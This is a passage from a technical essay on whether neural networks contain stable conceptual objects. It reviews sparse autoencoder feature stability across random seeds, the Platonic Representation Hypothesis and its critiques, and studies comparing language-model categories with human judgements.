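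Researchers tested whether features divide into smaller parts by training a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. This "meta" dictionary had 2,304 entries and described each original feature with about four of them. The feature for Albert Einstein split into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. In the toy case, the same procedure could recover "tree" from a dictionary containing only "oak" and "pine", as the part their directions share.

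There is moderate evidence that the pieces are meaningful. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each piece, then had to pick which of five features a set of descriptions belonged to. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing, though it was working from its own descriptions. The meta dictionary accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation among the original directions, so much of what makes the Einstein feature distinctive may lie outside the pieces. A direction that resembles a sum of "scientist" and "Germany" could still work as a single unit in the model's later computation. The result counts against treating a dictionary as a list of the model's smallest parts, but it doesn't show that the model has no object for Einstein.

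### The same data, a different seed

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which an autoencoder starts training. If a dictionary describes objects that exist in the model, changing the seed should change the dictionary very little. Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, with the same eight billion tokens in the same order, and changed only the seed. They then matched the 32,768 features of one autoencoder one-to-one with those of the other, maximizing the overall similarity of the pairs. They counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both for the directions that detect the feature and for the directions that write it into the copy.

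Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. The figure was 30 per cent for a dictionary of about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model. Across nine Pythia runs with different seeds, about 35 per cent of the features in a given run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries.

Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its behaviour well in an automatic test. The feature paired with it in the other run responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. A feature that is easy to name may therefore not appear in another run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than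 a list of the features the model truly uses.

Runs with different seeds could produce different features partly because some properties need more than one direction. Leask and colleagues mention work by Engels and others on GPT-2, in which a cluster of features for the days of the week forms a cycle. Describing a position on a circle takes two numbers, so a dictionary made of single directions has to divide the circle among several features. Suppose a model stored the yearly cycle of an oak as a circle, from buds through full leaf to bare branches. One run might cover it with three features, 120 degrees apart. Another might place its three halfway between those, so that each is 60 degrees from its nearest counterparts, with a cosine similarity of 0.5. Both runs would describe the circle equally well, but no feature would count as shared, and the stable object would be the plane that contains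 the circle.

### Do the features that recur matter most?

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues offer the most detailed reply to these doubts in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different seed. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of those runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. About 52 per cent of features were stable and 10 per cent were unstable.

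They then removed features and put the resulting copies back into GPT-2 in place of the original activations. Unstable features are active less often, on 0.18 per cent of tokens compared with 0.44 per cent, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable one. Removing unstable features still barely affected the quality of the copy or GPT-2's predictions of the next token, while removing stable ones did much more damage. The two groups also responded to different things. Automatic descriptions mentioned a substring for 39 per cent of unstable features and 11 per cent of stable ones, and included the word "phrase" for 4 per cent of unstable features and 32 per cent of stable ones.

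This suggests that a feature for trees in general, if GPT-2's dictionaries contain one, is more likely to recur than a feature for words containing "tre". But the removals measured average effects for randomly chosen groups of features, so a feature for baobabs could be unstable and still matter a lot in the few sentences that mention baobabs. Gerasimov and colleagues also built dictionaries from the features that recurred most and trained them further. Some features then drifted towards less reproducible directions. The researchers take this as a sign that such directions can help with the copying.

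Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison with an untrained network is the best evidence that the tool doesn't create everything it finds. Heap and colleagues had already shown that sparse autoencoders trained on networks with random weights still produce features with plausible automatic descriptions. One likely reason is that even random layers give similar activations for repeated uses of the same word, so a feature for "tree" could appear in a network that has learned nothing. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the test with an untrained GPT-2, the descriptions could still score highly, but the share of stable features fell sharply. Much of what recurs in the trained GPT-2 must therefore depend on what the model learned.

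They also offer an explanation for the unstable features, which generalises the example of the circle. In an artificial dataset, they built each activation from eight of 100 known directions. Eighty of the directions were unrelated to one another, and the other twenty all lay in one plane. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the eighty almost every time, but a feature learned for one of the twenty reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. In GPT-2, the unstable features from different runs also covered much the same region of activation space, although the individual features didn't match.

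The comparison with a plane has limits. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, GPT-2's unstable features spread over several hundred dimensions, roughly 60 per cent of those available. Two regions that large would overlap considerably by chance. The researchers present the mechanism as one cause of instability, not necessarily the only one.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied which features recur in Pythia-70m. Features with many similar neighbours in their own dictionary were more likely to recur. The researchers had expected isolated features to be more stable, since a direction with no close neighbours leaves an autoencoder little choice. Matched features also responded to the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, compared with almost zero for the second-best matches. This suggests that they did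 not pass the 0.7 test just by luck in a crowded region. If "oak", "pine" and "willow" have features in a dictionary, those features are probably close neighbours, which would make them more likely to recur.

In the same experiments, the share of stable features depended heavily on the settings. Across three seeds, 64 per cent of the dictionary was stable with 64 active features per token, 56 per cent with 128, and only 3 per cent with 256. Most features in the last dictionary were hardly ever active, but even among the rest only about 16 per cent were stable. The type of autoencoder also mattered. Gerasimov and colleagues found 81 per cent of features stable when they used a penalty on activations instead of TopK, at a similar number of active features, but the autoencoder copied the model's activations less accurately. No single percentage can therefore be treated as the share of a model's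 objects that are real.

Paulo and Belrose, like Gerasimov and colleagues, retrained only the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged, so the variation they measured across seeds comes from the tool. *From Found to Designed* (Shani, 2026), which argues for building explicit concepts into language models, cites this instability as a sign that much of the conceptual structure recovered so far belongs to individual models. That conclusion doesn't follow from these experiments, because whether a second language model would contain the same objects is a separate question.

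Features that are stable across seeds can still reflect the tool's biases. In the toy case, a dictionary with two places should learn "oak" and "pine" from every seed, because that choice has the lowest loss, so "tree" would be missing every time. An absorbed "tree" feature could be just as reproducible, consistently failing to activate on oaks. Changing the seed reveals accidents of the starting weights but not a bias in the loss function, which is the same in every run. To detect that bias, a researcher would also have to vary the penalty and the size of the dictionary, and look for whatever "oak" and "pine" continue to share.

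## Do separately trained networks arrive at the same objects?

A feature that an autoencoder finds with every random seed could still be specific to the one language model whose activations it was trained on. To find out whether different networks arrive at "tree", researchers have to compare networks that were trained separately, sometimes on different kinds of data. They measure representational alignment, the degree to which two networks place the same inputs near each other and the same inputs far apart. They can't compare activations number by number, because the tenth number in one network's activations doesn't correspond to the tenth in another's.

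In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues propose that networks with different designs, training tasks and types of data are converging on a single statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. The researchers argue that pictures and sentences are likewise shadows of the same world, so networks that learn enough from either should represent it in much the same way. If so, an image network and a language model would contain roughly the same category "tree".

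### Ten nearest neighbours

Huh and colleagues tested this with pictures and their captions. An image network processes the pictures and a language model processes the captions. For each item $i$, one finds the $k$ items with the most similar activations in network $A$, does the same in network $B$, and calculates what share of these neighbours the two sets have in common. The score is the average over all $n$ items:

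$$\text{overlap}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

In an invented example with five captioned pictures and $k=2$, the image network relies mostly on shape, so it places the palm near the lamp post.

| Item | Image network's neighbours | Language model's neighbours | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| oak | pine, palm | pine, palm | 1 |
| pine | oak, pylon | oak, palm | 0.5 |
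| palm | oak, lamp post | oak, pine | 0.5 |
| pylon | lamp post, pine | lamp post, oak | 0.5 |
| lamp post | pylon, palm | pylon, oak | 0.5 |

The average is 0.6, but chance alone would give 0.5. Each item has only four possible neighbours, so if the networks were unrelated, each of its neighbours in the image network would have a 2 in 4 chance of also being its neighbour in the language model. For $n$ items with $k$ neighbours each, the overlap expected by chance is $k/(n-1)$. For 1,024 items and $k=10$, it is about 0.01.

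The original study used those numbers, with pictures and captions from Wikipedia. Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one network with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours tended to match those of the image networks. The scores reached only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, while unrelated networks would share about 0.1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether a score of 0.16 reflects strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with major differences left to explain. They also compared 78 image networks with one another and found that those that did well on more tasks were more alike.

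### Why would networks converge?

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect separately trained networks to develop similar representations. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. For example, a network that only has to tell trees from lamp posts could rely on greenness, but this would fail if it also had to recognise trees in winter. Second, larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best representation, if there is one. Third, training tends to favour simple solutions, which makes large networks less likely to find complicated ones that other networks don't share.

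They also prove convergence for an idealised world. In this world, a network learns to tell whether two observations, $a$ and $b$, occurred close together in time. Its best solution makes their similarity equal, apart from a constant, to

$$K(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Suppose trees appear in 10 per cent of moments, fallen leaves in 10 per cent, and both together in 5 per cent. They occur together five times as often as by chance, so their similarity is $\log 5$, or about 1.6. If every event has exactly one picture and one sentence, these probabilities are the same for pictures and sentences, and both networks learn the same similarities.

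Real sentences don't match pictures one to one, since "a tree" fits millions of different pictures. Huh and colleagues accept that two networks can't fully converge if their data contain different information. For example, words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to see how a picture could express a belief in free speech. Like the natural latents theorem, the proof assumes a match between the learners' observations that real networks don't have. The proof explains why convergence is possible, but we need measurements to know whether it happens.

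### Unrelated networks can look alike

Neighbour overlap ignores how far apart things are. The usual measure that takes this into account is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For each network, one makes a table $K$ with the similarity of every item to every other, and adjusts it so that each row and column averages zero. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two adjusted tables, treated as long lists of numbers:

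$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{ij}\bar K^A_{ij}\,\bar K^B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}(\bar K^A_{ij})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}(\bar K^B_{ij})^2}}$$

The two measures can give opposite results. Suppose that two networks each place six things along a line:

| | oak | pine | palm | pylon | lamp post | mast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 21 | 23 |
| Network B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 20 | 23 | 21 |

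CKA is 0.97, because both networks put the trees far from the metal poles. But the neighbour overlap for $k=1$ is zero, because every item's nearest neighbour differs between the networks. The oak's, for example, is the pine in one and the palm in the other. For $k=2$ the overlap is 1, because each item's two nearest neighbours are the other two items in its group. A researcher could therefore report near-perfect agreement or no agreement between the same two networks, depending on the measure and the choice of $k$.

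Unrelated networks can also get high CKA scores by chance. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that this chance level rises with the width of the networks, meaning how many numbers are in each activation. By a standard formula, if two unrelated networks each spread their activations evenly over 512 directions, their expected CKA on 1,024 items is 512/1,023, or about 0.5. Depth also inflates scores, because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers that could match by chance.

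Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling. They paired each picture with a random caption, repeated the whole calculation, including the choice of the best layers, and did this many times. They then found a threshold $c$ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescaled the real score $s$:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\,0\right)$$

The correction changes a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 to 0.2. Across 204 pairs of an image network and a language model, it reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85, which makes sense because its chance level depends only on $k$ and $n$.

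Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which things are near each other, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one. Networks that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours, but the reverse doesn't hold.

### Do the neighbours still match in a larger collection?

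Few pictures in a collection of 1,024 are really alike. If it has only three trees, each tree's ten nearest neighbours must include at least eight other things. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, therefore repeated the test with up to 15 million pictures and captions. The overlap between an image network called DINOv2 and a small language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for $k=10$, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for $k=1$. In a larger collection, the two can find different but reasonable neighbours. The image network may match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with one about the same model of car.

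Chance overlap also falls as a collection grows, and 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level for ten neighbours among 15 million items. But Koepke and colleagues point out that identical representations would agree at every level of detail. In the larger collections, overlap stayed much higher for pairs of networks that used the same medium, at 0.35 to 0.62, although one of these pairs was two sizes of the same language model. When the number of neighbours, $k$, was set to 1 per cent of the collection's size, overlap between pictures and text stayed stable as the collection grew. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1 per cent, so Koepke and colleagues argue that the original study had measured agreement only about broad categories.

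They then tested whether the captions caused the disagreement about details. They had another model write captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into labelled classes. Longer captions improved the match with the image networks, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words. The remaining difference therefore seems to lie in how the networks arrange the information, not just in what the captions leave out.

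However, their figures show some agreement on details within categories as well as on the categories themselves. One of their measures is the correlation between two networks' rankings of all pairwise distances. When they reduced each class to its average, this correlation was 0.79 between pictures and text, which is 84 per cent of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of image networks. Within a single class, the correlation between pictures and text was 77 to 85 per cent of the level among image networks. Relative to image networks, the rankings therefore matched nearly as well for members of a class as for the classes themselves.

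Koepke and colleagues also checked whether better language models still match image networks more closely. Among 55 language models, the newer ones didn't continue the earlier trend when the researchers measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge. The trend partly continued when they used tests closer to predicting text. They used the original 1,024 items throughout, so the larger collection can't explain the levelling off.

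### Links without lengths

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and uses them. Separating the two changes requires a global measure that ignores distances. For this, the paper connects all the items with the set of links that has the smallest total length, known as a minimum spanning tree. It calls the result a skeleton and counts the share of links that two networks' skeletons have in common. In the example with six things on a line, each skeleton has five links, and the networks share two of them, pine to palm and lamp post to mast, so the overlap is 0.4.

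On the same 204 pairs of networks, skeleton overlap generally rose with the models' ability even after calibration. It was also very closely correlated with neighbour overlap, at 0.968. You and colleagues then gave less credit to shared links whose lengths differed, using the weight

$$w=e^{-|\log d_A-\log d_B|/\tau}$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the rescaled lengths and a smaller $\tau$ makes the test stricter. A link of length 0.5 in one network and 0.6 in the other gets a weight of 0.83 for $\tau=1$ but only 0.16 for $\tau=0.1$. At these two settings, the skeletons kept 83 and 35 per cent of their original score, and neighbour overlap fell about as much. Lower scores are built into the test, so they don't show much by themselves. The better evidence is that the advantage of more capable models also faded as the test became stricter. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on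 relations, both local and global, much more than on distances.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, doubt that the skeleton adds much to nearest-neighbour overlap. A skeleton always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and in their tests these links made up about 88 per cent of those that two skeletons shared. Skeleton overlap is therefore mostly neighbour overlap for $k=1$. The remaining links matched more often than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues did not establish that this excess grows with model size.

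### Four studies, several standards

According to Shi and colleagues, these studies reach different conclusions partly because some test for stronger kinds of agreement than others. If two networks agree on every distance, they also agree on the order of the distances, and therefore on each item's neighbours and on the skeleton. Agreement on neighbours doesn't guarantee any of the stronger kinds. The Platonic hypothesis is about the strongest kind of agreement, but the main evidence for it concerns one of the weakest kinds. Changing $k$ or the size of the collection also changes the standard for agreement, and Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found to such changes.

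Shi and colleagues also argue that Gröger and colleagues' correction could have hidden real global convergence. When a score is taken from the best match across all layers, its threshold tends to be set by the layers with the highest chance similarity, even if the best match is elsewhere. For the first generation of LLaMA models, calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibration did not change the trend's sign in any of the four model families they tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right, especially since the LLaMA result rests on only three model sizes.

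Shi and colleagues' results are also a problem for the Aristotelian hypothesis. Huh and colleagues had capped extreme activations before comparing networks. When Shi and colleagues left out this step for BLOOMZ, another family of language models, the trend in neighbour overlap at middle depth went from 0.84 to −0.92. Whether larger models in that family matched the image networks better or worse therefore depended on a technical choice unrelated to categories such as "tree".

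The image networks and language models differed in which pairs of things were closer together, not just in the scale of their distances. Shi and colleagues tested this by looking for the best rule for converting one network's distances into the other's without changing their order. Allowing the rule to curve accounted for only about a tenth of a per cent more of the mismatch than a straight-line conversion did.

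Shi and colleagues also give a reason why more data might not make networks agree. In a simple linear autoencoder, the encoder can stretch or skew its representation as long as the decoder reverses the change. The output, and therefore the reconstruction error, is the same for every version, however many examples there are. With plain training, none of 48 pairs of runs met their standards for agreement in neighbours, distances or CKA at any finite sample size. Adding weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, made agreement reliable once there were enough examples. This fits Huh and colleagues' point about simplicity, but it means that agreement can depend on how engineers train the networks as well as on the world.

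### Untrained networks agree even more

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average CKA between two models was 0.612 if they were trained and 0.864 if they were untrained. Neighbour overlap for $k=5$ also fell with training, from 0.592 to 0.435.

These are raw CKA scores, so some of the similarity could come from the models' width. But chance can't explain the neighbour overlap, which would be about 0.006 for unrelated models. Even if each question's neighbours were random picks from its own set of 200, one of four such sets, the overlap would be about 0.025. Usama and Chang attribute much of the similarity to the transformer design that all the models share. The wording of the questions probably contributes too. Even random layers respond similarly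 to repeated words, so two untrained models may both put a question next to others that share its vocabulary.

Usama and Chang infer that training drives models apart. That is correct for these scores, but it doesn't refute convergence, because untrained models may be similar to each other in different ways than trained models are. Two untrained models might both put "The tree lost its leaves" next to the similarly worded "The team lost its lead", while two trained models might both put it next to "The oak was bare by November", which has a similar meaning. The second kind of similarity is more relevant to whether models share an object for "tree", even if its score is lower.

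Agreement between the trained models also varied by layer. Usama and Chang trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether its answer would be correct. The average CKA similarity between models was 0.875 up to the first layer where the probe did better than guessing, but 0.274 in later layers. So the models seem to process questions similarly but arrive at their answers differently. Similarity in the early layers therefore doesn't show that "tree" has the same role in both models' later layers.

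### Is the agreement just shared human data?

A sceptic can explain most of this agreement without supposing that networks have found the structure of reality. People photograph things that interest them, such as trees, usually put them in the middle of the picture, and name them in captions. An image network and a language model may be trained on separate data, but both learn from what people chose to record. Koepke and colleagues say they would expect overlapping internet data to produce agreement about broad categories. Usama and Chang cite work by Li and colleagues that identifies overlap in datasets and tasks as a cause of similarity.

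The sceptic can add that the networks themselves are similar. Most of the recent ones are transformers, whether they process pictures or text. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often want AI systems to reason like people, and that the available hardware favours some designs over others.

A shared design can make two untrained language models respond alike to the same sentence, but it can't make an image network group pictures of oaks with pictures of pines based on their related captions. Untrained networks might match slightly across images and text if similar-looking pictures have captions with words in common. That wouldn't explain why, at least in the original tests, language models matched image networks better as they improved at predicting text.

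Shared data is harder to rule out as an explanation, but networks can learn similar features without training on the same dataset. Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which researchers joined the early layers of one image network to the later layers of another through a simple learned connection. One network was trained on ImageNet, which mostly shows objects, and the other on photographs of places. The combined network still performed well, but joining worked better at early layers, which tend to detect edges and similar patterns rather than trees.

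Colour is a better example. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in small photographs. The result looked roughly like the arrangement that language models learn from text, and both resembled the way people perceive colours. Although people chose what to photograph, nobody chose how often green pixels would appear next to brown ones.

A defender can also say that shared data and a shared world are compatible explanations. Photographs and captions agree about trees because there was a tree in front of the camera. Although people choose which parts of the world go into a network's training data, they don't invent the connection between trunks and leaves. This seems right, but it doesn't show that a network would still group oaks with palms if its data came from a source that wasn't meant to record trees, such as a satellite that measures only soil moisture. The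 cross-media experiments can't answer that question because people supplied both the pictures and the words.

### What a shared "tree" would need

Two networks can share a category and still have low neighbour overlap. Suppose a collection of a million pictures includes 10,000 of trees, and two networks both separate the trees perfectly from everything else but arrange them independently. For $k=10$, the overlap among the trees would be 10/9,999, or about 0.001. For $k=9{,}999$, it would be 1. The collapse that Koepke and colleagues found therefore counts against identical representations but not against a shared "tree", which only requires the networks to group the same pictures together. The stable overlap at 1 per cent of the collection is more relevant, and it supports shared categories of about that size.

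High overlap between two networks doesn't guarantee that either contains a category. Suppose both arrange plants by height in an evenly spaced line from moss to redwood. Every plant would have the same neighbours at the same distances in both networks, but neither network would have a boundary or a cluster that we could call "tree".

The comparisons also use activations for a whole picture or caption, which mix many properties. Two photographs of oaks may be neighbours because both show trees, or because both show a blue sky over a field. To find a shared object, a researcher would have to identify the part of each network that responds to trees and check that it affects later computations similarly in both. Even a match wouldn't show whether the category came from the plants or from people's habits of grouping them.

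Neighbour overlap does fairly well on the method reading, where the search may use no human labels, because nobody has to tell the networks which items are trees. But when one network takes captions as input and the other takes pictures, someone has to match the captions to the pictures, and a person usually wrote the captions. This matters more for vibes than for trees, because a caption for a photograph of a café may mention the lamp and the armchair but not the mood. If an image network grouped cafés by their vibe, its neighbours could differ from the language model's simply because nobody had written the vibe down.

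## How much of a language model's "tree" comes from human writing?

A language model trained only on text receives no pictures of trees, and nothing in the network's design is specific to plants. Whatever separates trees from pylons in its activations must therefore come from how people use words.

### From neighbouring words to a category

Suppose we count how often four words turn up soon after "tree", "bush" and "pole" in an invented corpus:

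| | "leaves" | "climb" | "roots" | "wire" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tree" | 8 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| "bush" | 7 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| "pole" | 0 | 5 | 0 | 8 |

The rows for "tree" and "bush" have a cosine similarity of 0.94, where 1 means identical proportions. The similarity between "tree" and "pole" is 0.31. The counts alone therefore group "tree" with "bush" rather than "pole", although "tree" and "pole" both occur with "climb".

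A network that predicts the next word can arrive at the same grouping without storing the table. In the simplest version, it keeps one list of numbers, $v_w$, for each word $w$ that it reads and another, $u_c$, for each word $c$ that might follow. It turns them into probabilities:

$$P(c\mid w)=\frac{e^{u_c\cdot v_w}}{\sum_{c'}e^{u_{c'}\cdot v_w}}$$

When $c$ does follow $w$, training moves $v_w$ a small step in the direction

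$$u_c-\sum_{c'}P(c'\mid w)\,u_{c'}$$

Each training step shifts a word's list of numbers in the direction of the list for the word that came next, minus the average list for the words the network predicted. Every "leaves" after "tree" moves the list for "tree" towards the one for "leaves", and every "leaves" after "bush" does the same for "bush". The steps cancel out on average once the predicted probabilities match how often each word comes next in the corpus. Those proportions are similar for "tree" and "bush", so the two words tend to end up with similar lists.

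The grouping also helps with rare words. If "hornbeam" occurs only a few times, near "leaves" and "roots", its list moves towards the list for "tree". The network will then give "climb" a reasonable probability after "hornbeam", even if the two words never appear together in the corpus.

A transformer works with whole passages, so it can also learn that "family tree" appears in different contexts from "oak tree". But its calculation uses only text about trees. People also describe dragons fairly consistently, with wings, scales and fire, so a language model presumably has an object for dragons even though they don't exist.

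### One Danish word for trees and timber

If categories come from patterns of use, they might differ between languages. The Danish linguist Louis Hjelmslev gave a famous example in *Prolegomena to a Theory of Language* (1943), which looks like this in slightly simplified form:

| | Danish | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| the living plant | træ | Baum | arbre |
| the material | træ | Holz | bois |
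| a small wood | skov | Wald | bois |
| a large forest | skov | Wald | forêt |

Hjelmslev argued that each language divides the same range of meaning in its own way. English "wood", like French "bois", covers both the material and a small group of trees.

A model that had learned only Danish would start from the same list of numbers for the plant and the timber, because Danish uses "træ" for both. Separating them would still help it predict the next words, since different words follow "Fuglen sidder i et træ" (the bird is sitting in a tree) and "Bordet er af træ" (the table is wooden). Differences in vocabulary should therefore matter most in the starting lists and less in later layers. Some trace of the shared starting list could remain, because each layer of a transformer only adds to the list it receives.

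Models trained on many languages may categorise things the way the most common language in their training data does. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler et al., 2024) had Llama 2 translate single words between languages other than English, such as French and Chinese, and converted each layer's activations into predictions of the next word. When the target language was Chinese, the middle layers' predictions favoured the English word, and the last layers' predictions favoured the Chinese one. This suggests that Llama 2 might split the Danish word "træ", which covers both trees and wood, into something like "tree" and "wood". But the experiment mostly used simple words with direct translations, so it doesn't show what happens when two languages divide things differently.

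### A tree without roots

In a small demonstration in *Ontologies in Design*, Haghighi, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for a picture of a tree, then added "I'm from Iran", and then made the request in Persian. The style changed to what the model apparently associated with Iran, but the tree stayed much the same, with an isolated trunk, a symmetrical half-circle of branches and no visible roots.

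Haghighi and colleagues point out that such a picture takes a lot for granted. A botanist might think of a tree as trading nutrients with the fungi around its roots, and it is debatable whether that tree is a separate individual or part of a network. People who count the roots and fungi as part of the tree have a different object in mind from people who count only what is above ground.

A few pictures can illustrate this point but can't measure how common the assumption is. A simpler explanation for the missing roots is that soil hides them and most photographs and drawings leave them out. GPT-4o can surely write that trees have roots, so the picture is better evidence of what the model treats as a typical tree than of everything its category includes.

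The researchers saw a similar pattern when they asked four older chatbots 14 questions, once each. When defining a human being, the chatbots started from a biological individual and considered other views only when someone explicitly asked for them. A corpus can therefore contain several versions of a category while the model's answers normally reflect the most common one.

### Which is the odd one out?

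Psychologists can compare categories without asking anyone to name them. They show a person three things and ask which is least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains that the third thing affects which two people pair. They might pair a tomato with milk if the third thing is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks.

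In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave this task to two models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. They used 1,854 everyday objects, which can form about 1.06 billion different sets of three. The models were given 4.7 million of these sets, matching an existing collection of judgements from 12,340 people. Gemini saw photographs, as the people had, while ChatGPT received the objects' names and short definitions.

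The next step was to find a few dimensions that could explain the choices. Each object $i$ gets a list $x_i$ of numbers that are never negative and mostly close to zero. The probability that someone pairs $i$ with $j$ and rejects $k$ is then

$$P=\frac{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}+e^{x_i\cdot x_k}+e^{x_j\cdot x_k}}$$

For example, the first number might measure how plant-like a thing is and the second how tall it is. If a tree is (2, 1), a bush (2, 0) and a lamp post (0, 1), the three products are 4 for tree and bush, 1 for tree and lamp post, and 0 for bush and lamp post. The lamp post then has a 94 per cent probability of being the odd one out. In the real analysis, a computer chose the numbers to fit the judgements, and people named the dimensions only afterwards.

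Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model, to match the 66 from the human data. Of these, 31 for ChatGPT-3.5 and 42 for Gemini had a correlation above 0.4 with a human dimension. That is a lenient standard, because two dimensions with a correlation of 0.4 share only 16 per cent of their variation. The models matched people more closely on broad categories. A simple classifier that used the dimensions to assign objects to 18 categories, such as food and animals, was right 83 per cent of the time with ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions, 78 per cent with Gemini's and 87 per cent with the human ones, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing.

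The method doesn't seem to create these dimensions by itself, since nobody could interpret the ones it produced from random activations. The models also differed systematically from people. People had dimensions for red, white, black and tubular things that the models lacked, while the models had separate ones for vegetables, livestock and headwear.

ChatGPT-3.5's result is weak evidence that the model formed the categories itself, because the prompts included definitions from dictionaries and Wikipedia, and a definition that calls an oak a tree already supplies the category. A model's written choices may also differ from what happens inside it. For Llama 3.1, whose activations researchers can read, similarities based on its choices correlated only 0.55 with similarities based on its activations.

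Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, gave a similar task to 77 open models, with 128 objects and 35,000 judgements per model. Neither size nor training on images made much difference to how closely a model resembled people. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to do what users ask, made a large difference. Part of the resemblance could therefore come from people shaping the model after it has learned from the corpus. But a tuned model may just be better at answering the question as posed, whatever its categories are like.

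### Concepts from next-word prediction alone

Studying a model trained only to predict the next word leaves out the effects of instruction tuning. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3 70B in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They gave the model descriptions of objects, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had it predict the matching word. It produced exactly the right word for 80 per cent of the objects with one worked example in the prompt, and for 89 per cent with 24 examples.

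Xu and colleagues represented each concept by the activation from which the model predicted the word, which avoids the ambiguity of words such as "bat". They then checked whether the relations between concepts stayed the same when the examples in the prompt changed. They compared the pattern of similarities between concepts with the pattern from a 120-example prompt, and found a correlation of 0.80 for a prompt with one example and 0.97 for a prompt with 24. This is fairly good evidence that these representations recur across inputs, as objects in a model must.

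They also compared the activations with people's choices of the odd one out among photographs. The activations predicted 52.4 per cent of the choices, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. Because people disagree, the best possible score was about 67.7 per cent, so the model achieved just over half of the possible improvement over guessing. FastText, an older method that learns one fixed list of numbers for each word, reached 43.5 per cent. Llama's mistakes were most common where people had relied on colour or texture.

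Xu and colleagues concede that a model doesn't necessarily use these representations when it writes ordinary text, so the representations may not meet the requirement that an object play a part in the model's computation. They also say their method doesn't yet cover differences between languages, so a Danish model might have a different stable structure.

An earlier paper, *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), compared the conceptual structures that different tasks yield for the same 30 items, and found that they were consistent for humans but not for language models. This is partly compatible with the later result, because a model could keep its concepts in the same relations across many versions of one task and still give conflicting answers when the task changes.

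### Do models compress categories more than people do?

Broad categories don't require a large modern model. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised classic studies from the 1970s in which people judged how well items such as "robin" or "chair" fitted categories such as "bird" or "furniture", giving 1,049 items in 34 categories. They took the lists of numbers that represent these items in more than 40 models and grouped each model's lists into as many clusters as there were human categories. They then scored how well the clusters matched the human categories, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement.

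The models' starting lists scored about 0.45 on average, and their best layers scored about 0.55. Word2Vec and GloVe, two methods from the early 2010s, did about as well as the large models at their best. Both methods learn from nearby words, much as in the toy table, so this result strongly supports the idea that patterns of use are enough for broad categories. Xu and colleagues' comparison with FastText suggests that larger models add finer distinctions.

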